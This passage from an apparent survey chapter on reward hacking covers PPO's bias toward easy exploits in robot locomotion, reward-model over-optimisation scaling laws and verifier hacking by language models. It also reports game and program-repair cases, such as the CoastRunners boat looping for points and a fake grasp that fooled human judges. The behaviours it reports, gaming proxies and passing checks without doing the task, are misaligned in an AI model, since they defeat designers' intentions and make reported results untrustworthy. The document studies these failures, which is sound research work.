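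Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, demonstrated the effect with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In both runs, the worst action began with a probability of 94 per cent. When the best action began with 5 per cent and the second-best with 1 per cent, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped those two probabilities, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Both runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise did not cause the difference.

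They also proved that the policy always reaches the best action eventually. After t updates, it falls short of the best reward by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the policy ever gives the best action. If c is one in a million, this guarantee is not useful for the first trillion updates.

None of these figures applies directly to legged robots, whose policies sample motor commands from normal distributions instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions. The two cases are still similar enough for the figures to be relevant, because PPO follows the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each update, before clipping takes effect.

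The same weakness appears when the reward changes during training. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested a softmax learner in matching pennies, a game it wins by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner adapted slowly after the switch, and much more slowly when it was also given the pointless option of forfeiting the round. PPO is in a similar position when a designer discovers an exploit halfway through training, corrects the reward and continues with the same policy. Starting again from an untrained network may be quicker.

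Hennes and colleagues removed the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm. Mei and Osband kept the factor but gave very little weight to rare actions with negative advantages, which keep the policy trapped. This made escape much faster with a list of separate actions. They found a case in which their method gets stuck when several states share a network, but in an image-recognition test with a shared network, it still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

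### Too few robots to see a rare behaviour

Computing an exact gradient requires the reward that every behaviour would earn, but PPO estimates the gradient from sampled episodes. If 4,096 robots each run one episode, the first batch contains about 41 exploits and, on average, 0.004 episodes of walking.

Walking is unlikely to appear even over a whole training run. Rudin and colleagues trained for 1,500 updates and found that each robot needed about 25 steps per update. At 50 steps a second, that is 750 seconds per robot, or about 154,000 full episodes across 4,096 robots. Even if the probability of walking stayed at one in a million per episode, the chance of seeing it once would be about one in seven, so its slow rise in the table would probably never begin.

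One lucky episode of walking wouldn't be enough for PPO to learn it. If walking were a single action with a probability of one in a million, clipping would remove the incentive to raise that probability beyond 1.2 in a million in that update, and the next batch would almost certainly contain no walking. Walking actually consists of many small actions, and PPO can make each of them more likely. If all 25 actions in a half-second stretch became 20 per cent more likely, the whole stretch would become about 95 times more likely, but its probability would still be only about one in 10,000.

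The update that Hennes and colleagues prefer is not a simple fix here. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that it is noisier when it learns from sampled actions, because it has to divide by each action's probability. One sampled episode of walking would count a million times, but so would an equally rare fluke. Morrill and colleagues therefore cap the correction, which loses some of the speed.

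The example exaggerates the problem in one respect. Robots don't have to stumble on a complete walk, because even half a clumsy step earns some of a reward for speed. Rudin and colleagues trained ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. The exploit has the advantage when it earns more reward than these partial attempts.

### What makes a solution cheap

Before training, researchers can estimate some of what makes a solution easy to learn, so calling it "cheap" means more than that PPO found it first.

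The most obvious obstacle is coordination. If an untrained policy gets each necessary movement right one time in ten, a behaviour that needs two movements turns up once in a hundred episodes, and one that needs six turns up once in a million, which are the starting probabilities in the example. In *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a Go1 robot that eventually jumped 90 centimetres forward. To get off the ground, the robot must first crouch and then push hard with its legs, and it gets no reward for height until it has done both. They warn that such a robot is prone to settling into standing still, which safely earns it small rewards.

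The main remedy for this stage was to start training episodes with the robot at a random height and with a random upward speed. A robot already in the air receives the rewards for height before it has learned to take off. This gives PPO samples it would otherwise lack, without increasing the reward for jumping.

PPO also tends to find behaviours it can reach through small improvements. When the target was some distance away, Atanassov and colleagues identified walking or crawling there as another easy solution. Each slightly longer crawl gets the robot slightly closer and increases the reward, whereas a weak jump may end in a fall. The researchers trained the robot to jump on the spot first, then over longer distances and finally over obstacles, so that each new task was close to something it could already do.

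Penalties for effort reduce the lead of any behaviour that takes more work. In the three-behaviour example, suppose penalties on torque and joint motion take 0.05 points more from walking than from the exploit. Walking's lead halves and the wait doubles to 184. If the difference exceeds 0.1 points, the exploit becomes the best policy and walking never overtakes it. Atanassov and colleagues saw the same danger in the jumping task, where a robot can keep its energy and acceleration penalties low by standing. They combined rewards and penalties by multiplying rather than adding, so a robot that earns few positive rewards gains little by saving energy.

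The finished robot's success doesn't show how much each of these changes contributed, but together they suggest that the reward alone was not enough for PPO to learn to jump.

Discounting also favours early rewards. At 50 steps a second and a discount of 0.99, a reward five seconds away counts for about 8 per cent as much as an immediate one. In the jumping task, the robot collected rewards for its posture at every step on the ground, while the rewards for landing in the right place came once, at the end.

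PPO's short batches add to this. Each robot contributes about half a second of data per update, so later rewards affect the policy only through the critic's predictions. The critic can't learn that a crouch leads to a valuable jump until some robot has jumped. Rudin and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when they used so many robots that each contributed only a very short stretch of data.

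Exploration noise favours behaviours that are hard to disrupt. PPO scores a policy with random variation added to its commands, so a gait that needs precise balance scores lower in training than it would without noise. Suppose the noise gives a walking robot a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, and a fall ends the episode. This has about the same effect as applying a discount factor of 0.99 a second time, which roughly halves the return. A walk that would return 1.1 without noise then returns about 0.55, less than the 1 the robot would get by lying safely on the ground.

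Van Marum and colleagues stopped the Digit robot from hopping by changing only the noise settings. Sabatini and colleagues found that their robots, trained with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) instead of PPO, learned faster and more reliably when they began with small random movements around their normal posture. Neither result is a direct test, which would measure how well an exploit and a good gait tolerate the same noise.

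Termination conditions can also favour an easy solution, even though designers often add them to prevent one. Suppose a robot earns 1 point a second by standing and 2 by walking, but falls whenever it tries to walk. If a fall ends the episode, an attempt to walk earns more than standing only if the robot stays up for at least 1.4 seconds. Training on shorter attempts therefore pushes the robot towards standing still.

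A penalty for falling raises this threshold. In the humanoid rewards that Sabatini and colleagues used, the penalty for one fall cancels the reward from 200 steps, or four seconds, of perfect speed tracking. Their humanoids walked anyway, but with a penalty this large, early attempts that end in a fall lose a lot of reward.

### Exploration that shrinks

A policy that improves also becomes more predictable, because making good actions more likely makes the others less likely. In the slow run by Mei and colleagues, the best action's probability fell before it rose. On a robot, the width of the bell curves usually also adjusts during training. If a policy relies on an exploit that works best with steady commands, narrower curves yield more reward, so training narrows them and the robot tries fewer alternatives.

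The usual countermeasure is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. Schulman and colleagues describe it as optional in PPO and left it out of their robot comparison. Sabatini and colleagues used a small bonus and doubled it for one of their humanoids.

Mei and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus speeds up learning even with exact gradients, because it keeps every action's probability above some minimum. However, the bonus also prevents the policy from always choosing the best behaviour. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the ideal policy in the three-behaviour example would walk 73 per cent of the time and use the exploit for most of the rest. One remedy they suggest is to train with the bonus first and then switch it off.

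They also caution that this kind of exploration ignores the learner's uncertainty. It spreads probability equally over all actions, whether or not they are likely to be informative. On a legged robot, this mostly produces more twitching, which rarely leads to walking.

These results come from small sets of actions, so they support the mechanism but don't show how quickly it works in PPO. A direct test on a robot would measure the width of the bell curves as the robot settles into an exploit, then check whether keeping them wide changes the outcome.

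### Best policy or merely the first

Some exploits, such as lying down when air time is rewarded at a flat rate, are the best available policy under the proxy. In these cases PPO is working correctly, and a better optimiser would find the same policy sooner. Other easy solutions are only local optima, probably including the dragging leg of the robot that Radosavovic and colleagues trained from scratch.

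The two cases can look almost identical during training. If walking earned 0.9 instead of 1.1 in the example, the exploit's share would stay within about one percentage point of the same curve until time 46. After that, walking would take over if it earned 1.1 and disappear if it earned 0.9.

A designer can tell the two apart by scoring the intended behaviour on the same proxy. If a recorded or hand-written gait is available, the designer can also start training from it and see whether PPO keeps it or switches to the exploit. A brief trial could miss the switch, because even under the fast replicator equation, an exploit that starts at 1 per cent with a lead of 0.1 needs 46 time units to overtake the gait.

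Strictly speaking, the exploit in the three-behaviour example isn't a local optimum, because a robot that walks in 1 per cent of its episodes and uses the exploit in the rest earns slightly more than one that always uses the exploit. Training can therefore increase the reward continuously by making walking more frequent, though extremely slowly. A robot that crawls faces a different obstacle, because it has to change how its joints move to turn its crawl into a walk, and the gaits in between may score worse than either.

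PPO therefore tends to find the easy solution first, but only under some conditions. This tendency fits the cases in which designers got a different behaviour from much the same reward by changing the starting state, the noise or the initial policy. It doesn't fit ANYmal, which always learned to trot although standing still would have been easier. Its reward rose with every small improvement in speed, so partial attempts at walking already earned more than standing.

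### Whether other optimisers would do better

The argument so far is not specific to PPO. The replicator equation modelled evolution before anyone applied it to policies, and an evolutionary algorithm also selects only from what it has tried. Evolution found cheap solutions in Sims's falling towers and Krčah's somersaulting poles. However, Sims scored his creatures on a full ten-second run, so a late gain counted as much as an early one. That should remove the advantage of early rewards, but not the advantage of simple bodies.

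SAC differs from PPO in two ways that could matter. Its basic objective rewards randomness, and it stores old data and learns from it repeatedly. Sabatini and colleagues' version keeps five million steps, or about 25 batches, so a rare success stays available long after PPO would have discarded it.

A comparison of SAC with PPO on seven legged robots used rewards that other people had designed for PPO. The two algorithms earned about the same reward on the four-legged robots, and SAC earned more on the humanoids. The comparison is fair for returns but gives little evidence about exploits. SAC also used a discount of 0.97, which reduces a reward five seconds away to 0.05 per cent of its value, so it depended even more on early rewards than PPO did.

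Diversity searches such as MAP-Elites have the clearest structural advantage, because a successful exploit can't replace a mediocre walk in a different slot. But they also keep every exploit that does well in its own slot, and someone has to choose among the results.

Dharna and colleagues call models trained by reinforcement learning "exceptionally prone" to hacking their objectives, but anecdotes don't show which optimisers do it more often. A fair test would run each optimiser many times with the same reward, simulator and computing budget, and count how often it ends in an exploit. None of these studies ran such a test, so they don't establish that PPO is more prone to exploits than the alternatives.

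### When PPO misses an exploit

The same weakness can protect a designer from an exploit. Suppose we swap the labels in the example, so that walking earns 1 and starts with a probability of 1 per cent, while an exploit earns 1.1 and starts at one in a million. PPO learns to walk, and with 4,096 robots it would probably never try the exploit. The reward looks sound because nothing has gone wrong, even though the proxy ranks the exploit above walking.

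An optimiser that explores little could train the simulated cheetah for a long time without finding the error in its speed sensor.

SAC's results on one humanoid, the G1, may be a milder example. SAC reached a higher final reward than PPO, but Sabatini and colleagues caution that high rewards on this robot didn't always come with natural movement, and they suggest the reward may need revision. They didn't measure how natural either algorithm's gait was, so this is only a hint that SAC found rewards that PPO missed.

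Methods that help PPO discover rare good behaviour can also help it discover rare exploits. Starting a robot in mid-air gives it its first experience of a high jump, but random starting states can also put it on its back with its feet in the air, where it receives a reward for air time from the first timestep.

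## How exploitation grows with optimisation and capability

A weak optimiser may miss an exploit, so a reward that looks sound after a short training run may fail after a longer one. Typically, the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, because the easiest ways to score better are also real improvements. For example, a robot rewarded for the time its feet spend off the ground stops shuffling and takes proper steps. Later, exploits become the easier way to gain proxy reward, and the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

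A designer who sees only the proxy can't see when the true reward starts to fall. To measure the decline, researchers need a task where they can also compute the true reward, without using it for training.

### A large reward model in place of people

Developers often train language models on the score from a reward model, a network that has learned from comparisons which of two answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes such a score too far. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human judges:

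1. The large reward model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They used PPO to train a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models, which served as the proxy.
4. They also scored the language model's answers with the large reward model, which served as the true reward.

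They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. This is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. It starts at zero and grows as the policy moves towards answers it would rarely have given before. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward closely followed

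$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly they wear off. The peak is where the slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At the peak, the true reward equals β times d. It falls back to its starting level of zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always e ≈ 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, returns to zero when d is about 7.4, and is negative after that.

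Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run whose true reward peaked after 1,000 steps would therefore have lost all its gains by about step 2,700.

The formula is an empirical fit, and it can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. A similar formula, d(α − βd), describes best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This second formula has passed a harder test, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data for n up to 1,000 and it still held on new data for n up to 60,000.

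The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues found that a larger proxy model lowers β and leaves α almost unchanged. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance.

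Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of data more closely, with a judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, their theory limits the gain in true reward to

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain. The amount of optimisation that is worthwhile therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data.

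In the experiments, the best true reward did rise with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the data. This growth is very slow, as increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raised √log M by only 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning.

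Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not over-optimise sooner. Their policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than the one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. They compared only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues found that the widely used KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

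Another option is to collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds would add βd log k to the true reward if α and β stayed the same in every round. The true reward would then peak at k times the distance and k times the height, so enough rounds would postpone over-optimisation almost indefinitely. They warned that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared.

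### More capable agents with lower true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked at capability more broadly. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four environments: traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They then varied the agent's resources. To vary network size, they trained separate policies whose parameter counts differed by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the environment.

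| What they increased | Environment | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Traffic, pandemic, glucose | Rose | Fell |
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of the car's acceleration | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Amount of testing for infection | Pandemic | No clear change | Fell slightly |

In the last two rows, the true reward fell although the proxy barely moved, so a designer watching only the proxy would have had no sign of the fall.

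Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. For four of these, the drop was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The clearest case is the car described earlier that learned to stop on the on-ramp. With smaller networks, the car merged and slowed the other cars slightly. It stopped only when the network was above a certain size.

A small network could probably have represented this exploit, since stopping a car only takes constant braking. The smaller networks may not have found it during training, which would fit PPO's difficulty with rare behaviour. Pan and colleagues didn't distinguish between networks that couldn't represent the exploit and networks that didn't find it.

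In the pandemic environment, larger networks imposed restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but the true reward also penalised the political damage from unexplained restrictions.

The glucose result is a less convincing example of failure. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would prefer the safer treatment even when it costs more, so whether the larger networks did worse depends on whose goal counts as the true reward.

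Abrupt drops are a problem for anyone who tests a reward on small models first, because the trend before a drop doesn't predict it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they report in detail did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

Greater capability can also improve the intended behaviour. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so both rewards rose, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Among coding agents, *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though no model closed the gap. Nearly all the models did well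 on the visible tests, so exploits could add little proxy reward, and the stronger models could more easily write software that worked.

A more capable agent is better at both the exploit and the intended behaviour. Its true reward is most at risk when the exploit earns more proxy reward than the intended behaviour and only more capable agents find it.

### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn geometrically. As in the proof by Skalse and colleagues, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and its return is linear in those coordinates. Together, the points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along it.

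Suppose a robot divides its time between standing, trotting and lying on its back. The proxy gives one point a second for each raised foot and one for matching the commanded speed, so standing earns 0, trotting 3 and lying down 4. The true reward is 8 for trotting and 0 for the other two. An untrained robot spends a third of its time on each.

| Stage | Standing | Trotting | Lying down | Proxy | True reward |
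|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| No standing left | 0% | 43% | 57% | 3.57 | 3.43 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 0 |

At first, the robot trots and lies down more and stands less, because trotting and lying down both earn more proxy reward than the average of the three behaviours. Once it has stopped standing altogether, it can lie down more only by trotting less. The proxy reward then keeps rising, but more slowly, while the true reward falls to zero.

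The same happens in larger problems. If training starts inside the solid and the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward must rise until the path hits a face. At each face, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. These turns make a fall more likely the longer optimisation continues.

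Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They blended the true reward with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure isn't an estimate for real projects, where designers choose their proxies deliberately. The experiments used value iteration, which computes the best policy from a full description of the environment, so the optimiser couldn't miss an exploit by exploring too little.

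### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. The designer first chooses θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training then stops before the first step for which

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}}\rVert$$

Distance here is distance between visit counts, and ‖R‖ is the gain per unit of distance when no face is in the way. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem has it right.)

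The rule works because a step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy reward by ‖R‖ cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward's direction may be up to θ away from the proxy's, on the opposite side from the step. The step could therefore lower the true reward if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ.

For the three-behaviour robot, the gain per unit of distance falls to 24 per cent of its initial value once the robot has stopped standing. The actual angle between the two rewards is 74 degrees, whose sine is 0.96, so the rule stops training at that point, where the true reward is the highest on the path.

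The rule prevented a fall in true reward in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward that training could have reached, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even if most of them would still rise. In the robot example, any θ above 14 degrees stops training at the same point. If the designer had chosen 20 degrees and the proxy had been perfect, stopping would have lost 0.43 points a second without preventing any fall in true reward.

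The designer also has to know θ. A value that is too small removes the guarantee, and one that is too large stops training sooner than necessary. Expert judgements of some behaviour could help estimate the angle. In a large environment, the visit counts are also hard to estimate, and the estimates are noisy.

### Rewards from a program

Many developers now train language models on rewards from a verifier, a program that checks each answer. A verifier can be exact for arithmetic, but most are imperfect. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and used the original verifier to measure the true reward.

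Moderate random errors by the verifier slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. The same was true when the verifier always rejected correct answers in a certain format, because the model learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, the model soon earned the reward almost every time, and its accuracy stopped improving.

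In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and still mostly reasoned correctly, so its accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When it was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Only the keyword differed between the two rules, so the loss of accuracy depended on the behaviour that the model associated with each keyword.

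A verifier's initial error rate therefore predicts the outcome poorly. Some runs collapsed even though the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at first. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) likewise found, in 325 coding runs, that a model that exploits the tests more often at the start doesn't necessarily come to rely on exploits sooner.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can check reasons as well as answers. A model with 4 billion parameters explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. It can cite any of ten features, such as the user's role, and a program works out exactly which of them matter. The true reward is highest when the model cites all the relevant features and no others. Before training, the model scored 0.731.

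| Training reward | True reward after 150 steps |
|---|---|
| Exact check of the cited features | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| Check that treats some similar features as the same | 0.825 (average of two runs) |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
| Share of the relevant features cited | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 |

The bottom two rewards have no penalty for irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three settled the decision. Under the reward in the last row, the proxy reached 0.940 while the true reward fell. The reward for a correct decision failed instead because the model was soon right almost every time. Every answer earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

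The margins on these scores are about 0.02, so the drop from 0.731 to 0.714 could be noise, but the drop to 0.667 is less likely to be. In ten further runs with other models, software and settings, the reward that encouraged padding always led to a lower true reward than the exact check. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs, but its size varied too much to predict.

True reward may not rise even early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that favoured surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero.

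### When errors in the proxy stay harmless

Some proxy errors can't make the true reward rise and then fall as optimisation increases. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always exactly one point too high still ranks every answer correctly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* notes that the true reward can also fall first and then recover.

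For errors that vary from answer to answer, the outcome depends partly on how common very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy as the true reward plus an error:

$$U = V + X$$

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the true reward V and an error X, which are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with a proxy score of 10 then has an expected true reward of 5, and one with a score of 100 has an expected true reward of 50. Stronger optimisation always helps here, because the expected true reward rises by half of any increase in the proxy score.

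If the error X is heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/x² of exceeding x, an answer with a proxy score of 10 has an expected true reward of about 0.3, and one with a score of 100 has only 0.03. A very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from an exceptionally good answer, so extreme optimisation selects for errors and ends up no better than picking answers at random.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. With the heavy-tailed error above, about one answer in a million has an error over 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand gains at least one point of proxy reward on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. If it instead favours answers with errors over a million, it can make the same gain with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² measure would be about 1 in both cases, so a penalty on it would be much harder to evade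 in this way.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two modest-sized reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by roughly 0.02. They suggest that future reward models could still have heavy-tailed errors, and note that a bounded reward removes this particular danger.

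Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the error is also independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think this condition probably fails in practice. The fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured also suggests that it fails. They show that independent, normally distributed noise on a normally distributed true reward would make the true reward rise steadily with the proxy, so something else must have caused the fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained.

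El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that, in their setting, the tail of the error determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and finds that the relationship between them also matters. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the true reward is small, so the highest proxy scores coincide with the lowest true rewards. A fixed reward rate for the time a robot's feet spend in the air has the same fault, because it overrates the robot most when it is lying on its back and not walking.

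## The same failure in games, manipulation and language models

A reward for air time doesn't measure whether the robot is walking. Two other gaps are common in the proxies used in games and software. Some proxies reward an event every time it happens, even when the agent has made no progress on the task. Others rely on a human or automatic judge that can't check the part of the result that matters.

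### Rewards that can be collected again and again

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers expected a high score to mean a good race. The boat they trained, mentioned earlier, outscored human players by an average of 20 per cent. It circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It also caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. According to OpenAI, no boat can score that much by completing the course normally.

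Some invented numbers show why a loop like this is hard to beat. Suppose the course has 50 one-point targets and takes 100 seconds, while the lagoon yields three points every five seconds. The course then earns 0.5 points a second until it ends, while the lagoon earns 0.6 indefinitely. With a discount of 0.99 per second, circling forever is worth 60 points at the start and finishing the course about 32. A bonus for crossing the line would arrive 100 seconds later, so it would have to exceed 77 points, more than all the targets on the course combined, to make finishing the better choice.

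DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best, although in OpenAI's account the points were the game's own score. A safer shaping reward would subtract points for lost ground, so a boat that returned to its starting point would gain nothing. OpenAI suggested imitating human players or asking people to rate the boat's runs, but didn't report testing either idea in its post.

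A similar loop appeared in a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy, measured in lost hit points or shield points. The Protoss, one of the game's factions, have shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let their shields recover and then attacked them again. For example, killing a unit with 100 hit points and 50 shield points at once would earn 150. Each time its shields recovered, the agents could earn up to 50 more, but only while the unit was alive.

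The designers patched this exploit, though Dharna and colleagues don't say how. Deducting a point for every shield point an enemy regained would have removed the incentive.

Dropping the reward for damage altogether would not have prevented exploits, because agents trained without any shaping reward learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought competently. The designers changed the boundary rules to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues describe this exploit as following the shield exploit, but Jakob Foerster, who supplied the story, places it in the first experiments without shaping, so it isn't clear which came first.

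An agent that learned to play Pokémon Red had a subtler version of the problem. The game rarely rewards anything a beginner does, so the agent's developer, Whidden, added a reward for novelty. His program stored small copies of the screens the agent had seen and rewarded it whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. This got the agent out of its starting room. Once outdoors, it stayed near moving water, flowers and people walking about, because the animations kept combining into screens that counted as new.

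A few animations are enough for this, since five independent ones with four frames each produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different screens from a single spot. Unlike the targets in the lagoon, each screen earns a reward only once, but the agent can collect all of these rewards by standing still. Whidden raised the amount by which a screen had to differ to earn a reward, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. With a higher threshold, the agent could also miss rewards for real places that look alike, but that doesn't seem to have mattered here.

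### Judges that see only part of the result

A person who watched the boat for a minute would have rejected its policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) put such a person into the training loop. The researchers showed people two video clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network then learned a reward that predicted the answers:

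$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Here R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over each clip. If the sums are equal, people should prefer each clip half the time. If one sum is a point higher, they should prefer that clip about 73 per cent of the time. The policy learned from this predicted reward while people continued to compare new clips.

The method can replace a reward that is difficult to write by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to make. A reward that the researchers spent two hours writing themselves produced a less elegant flip.

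The method failed when the task was to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked to the judge like a grasp. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on camera, judges have no basis for preferring one over the other, and the learned reward will score them equally. Training then doesn't reward the finger control that a real grasp needs.

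*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* claims that collecting human judgements throughout training prevents the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This helps when the learned reward doesn't match what people want, because their new judgements can correct it. In the grasping task, the judges were mistaken too, so more judgements from the same camera would have repeated the error. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

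Automatic checks can be just as easy to satisfy. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes random changes to the code, counts how many tests each version passes, and produces more variants of the versions that pass the most. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) reports that MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg's repair was to output an empty list every time.

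An empty list counts as sorted because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. For a sort to be correct, the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, but the tests didn't check this. Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, reports that adding tests led to a better repair.

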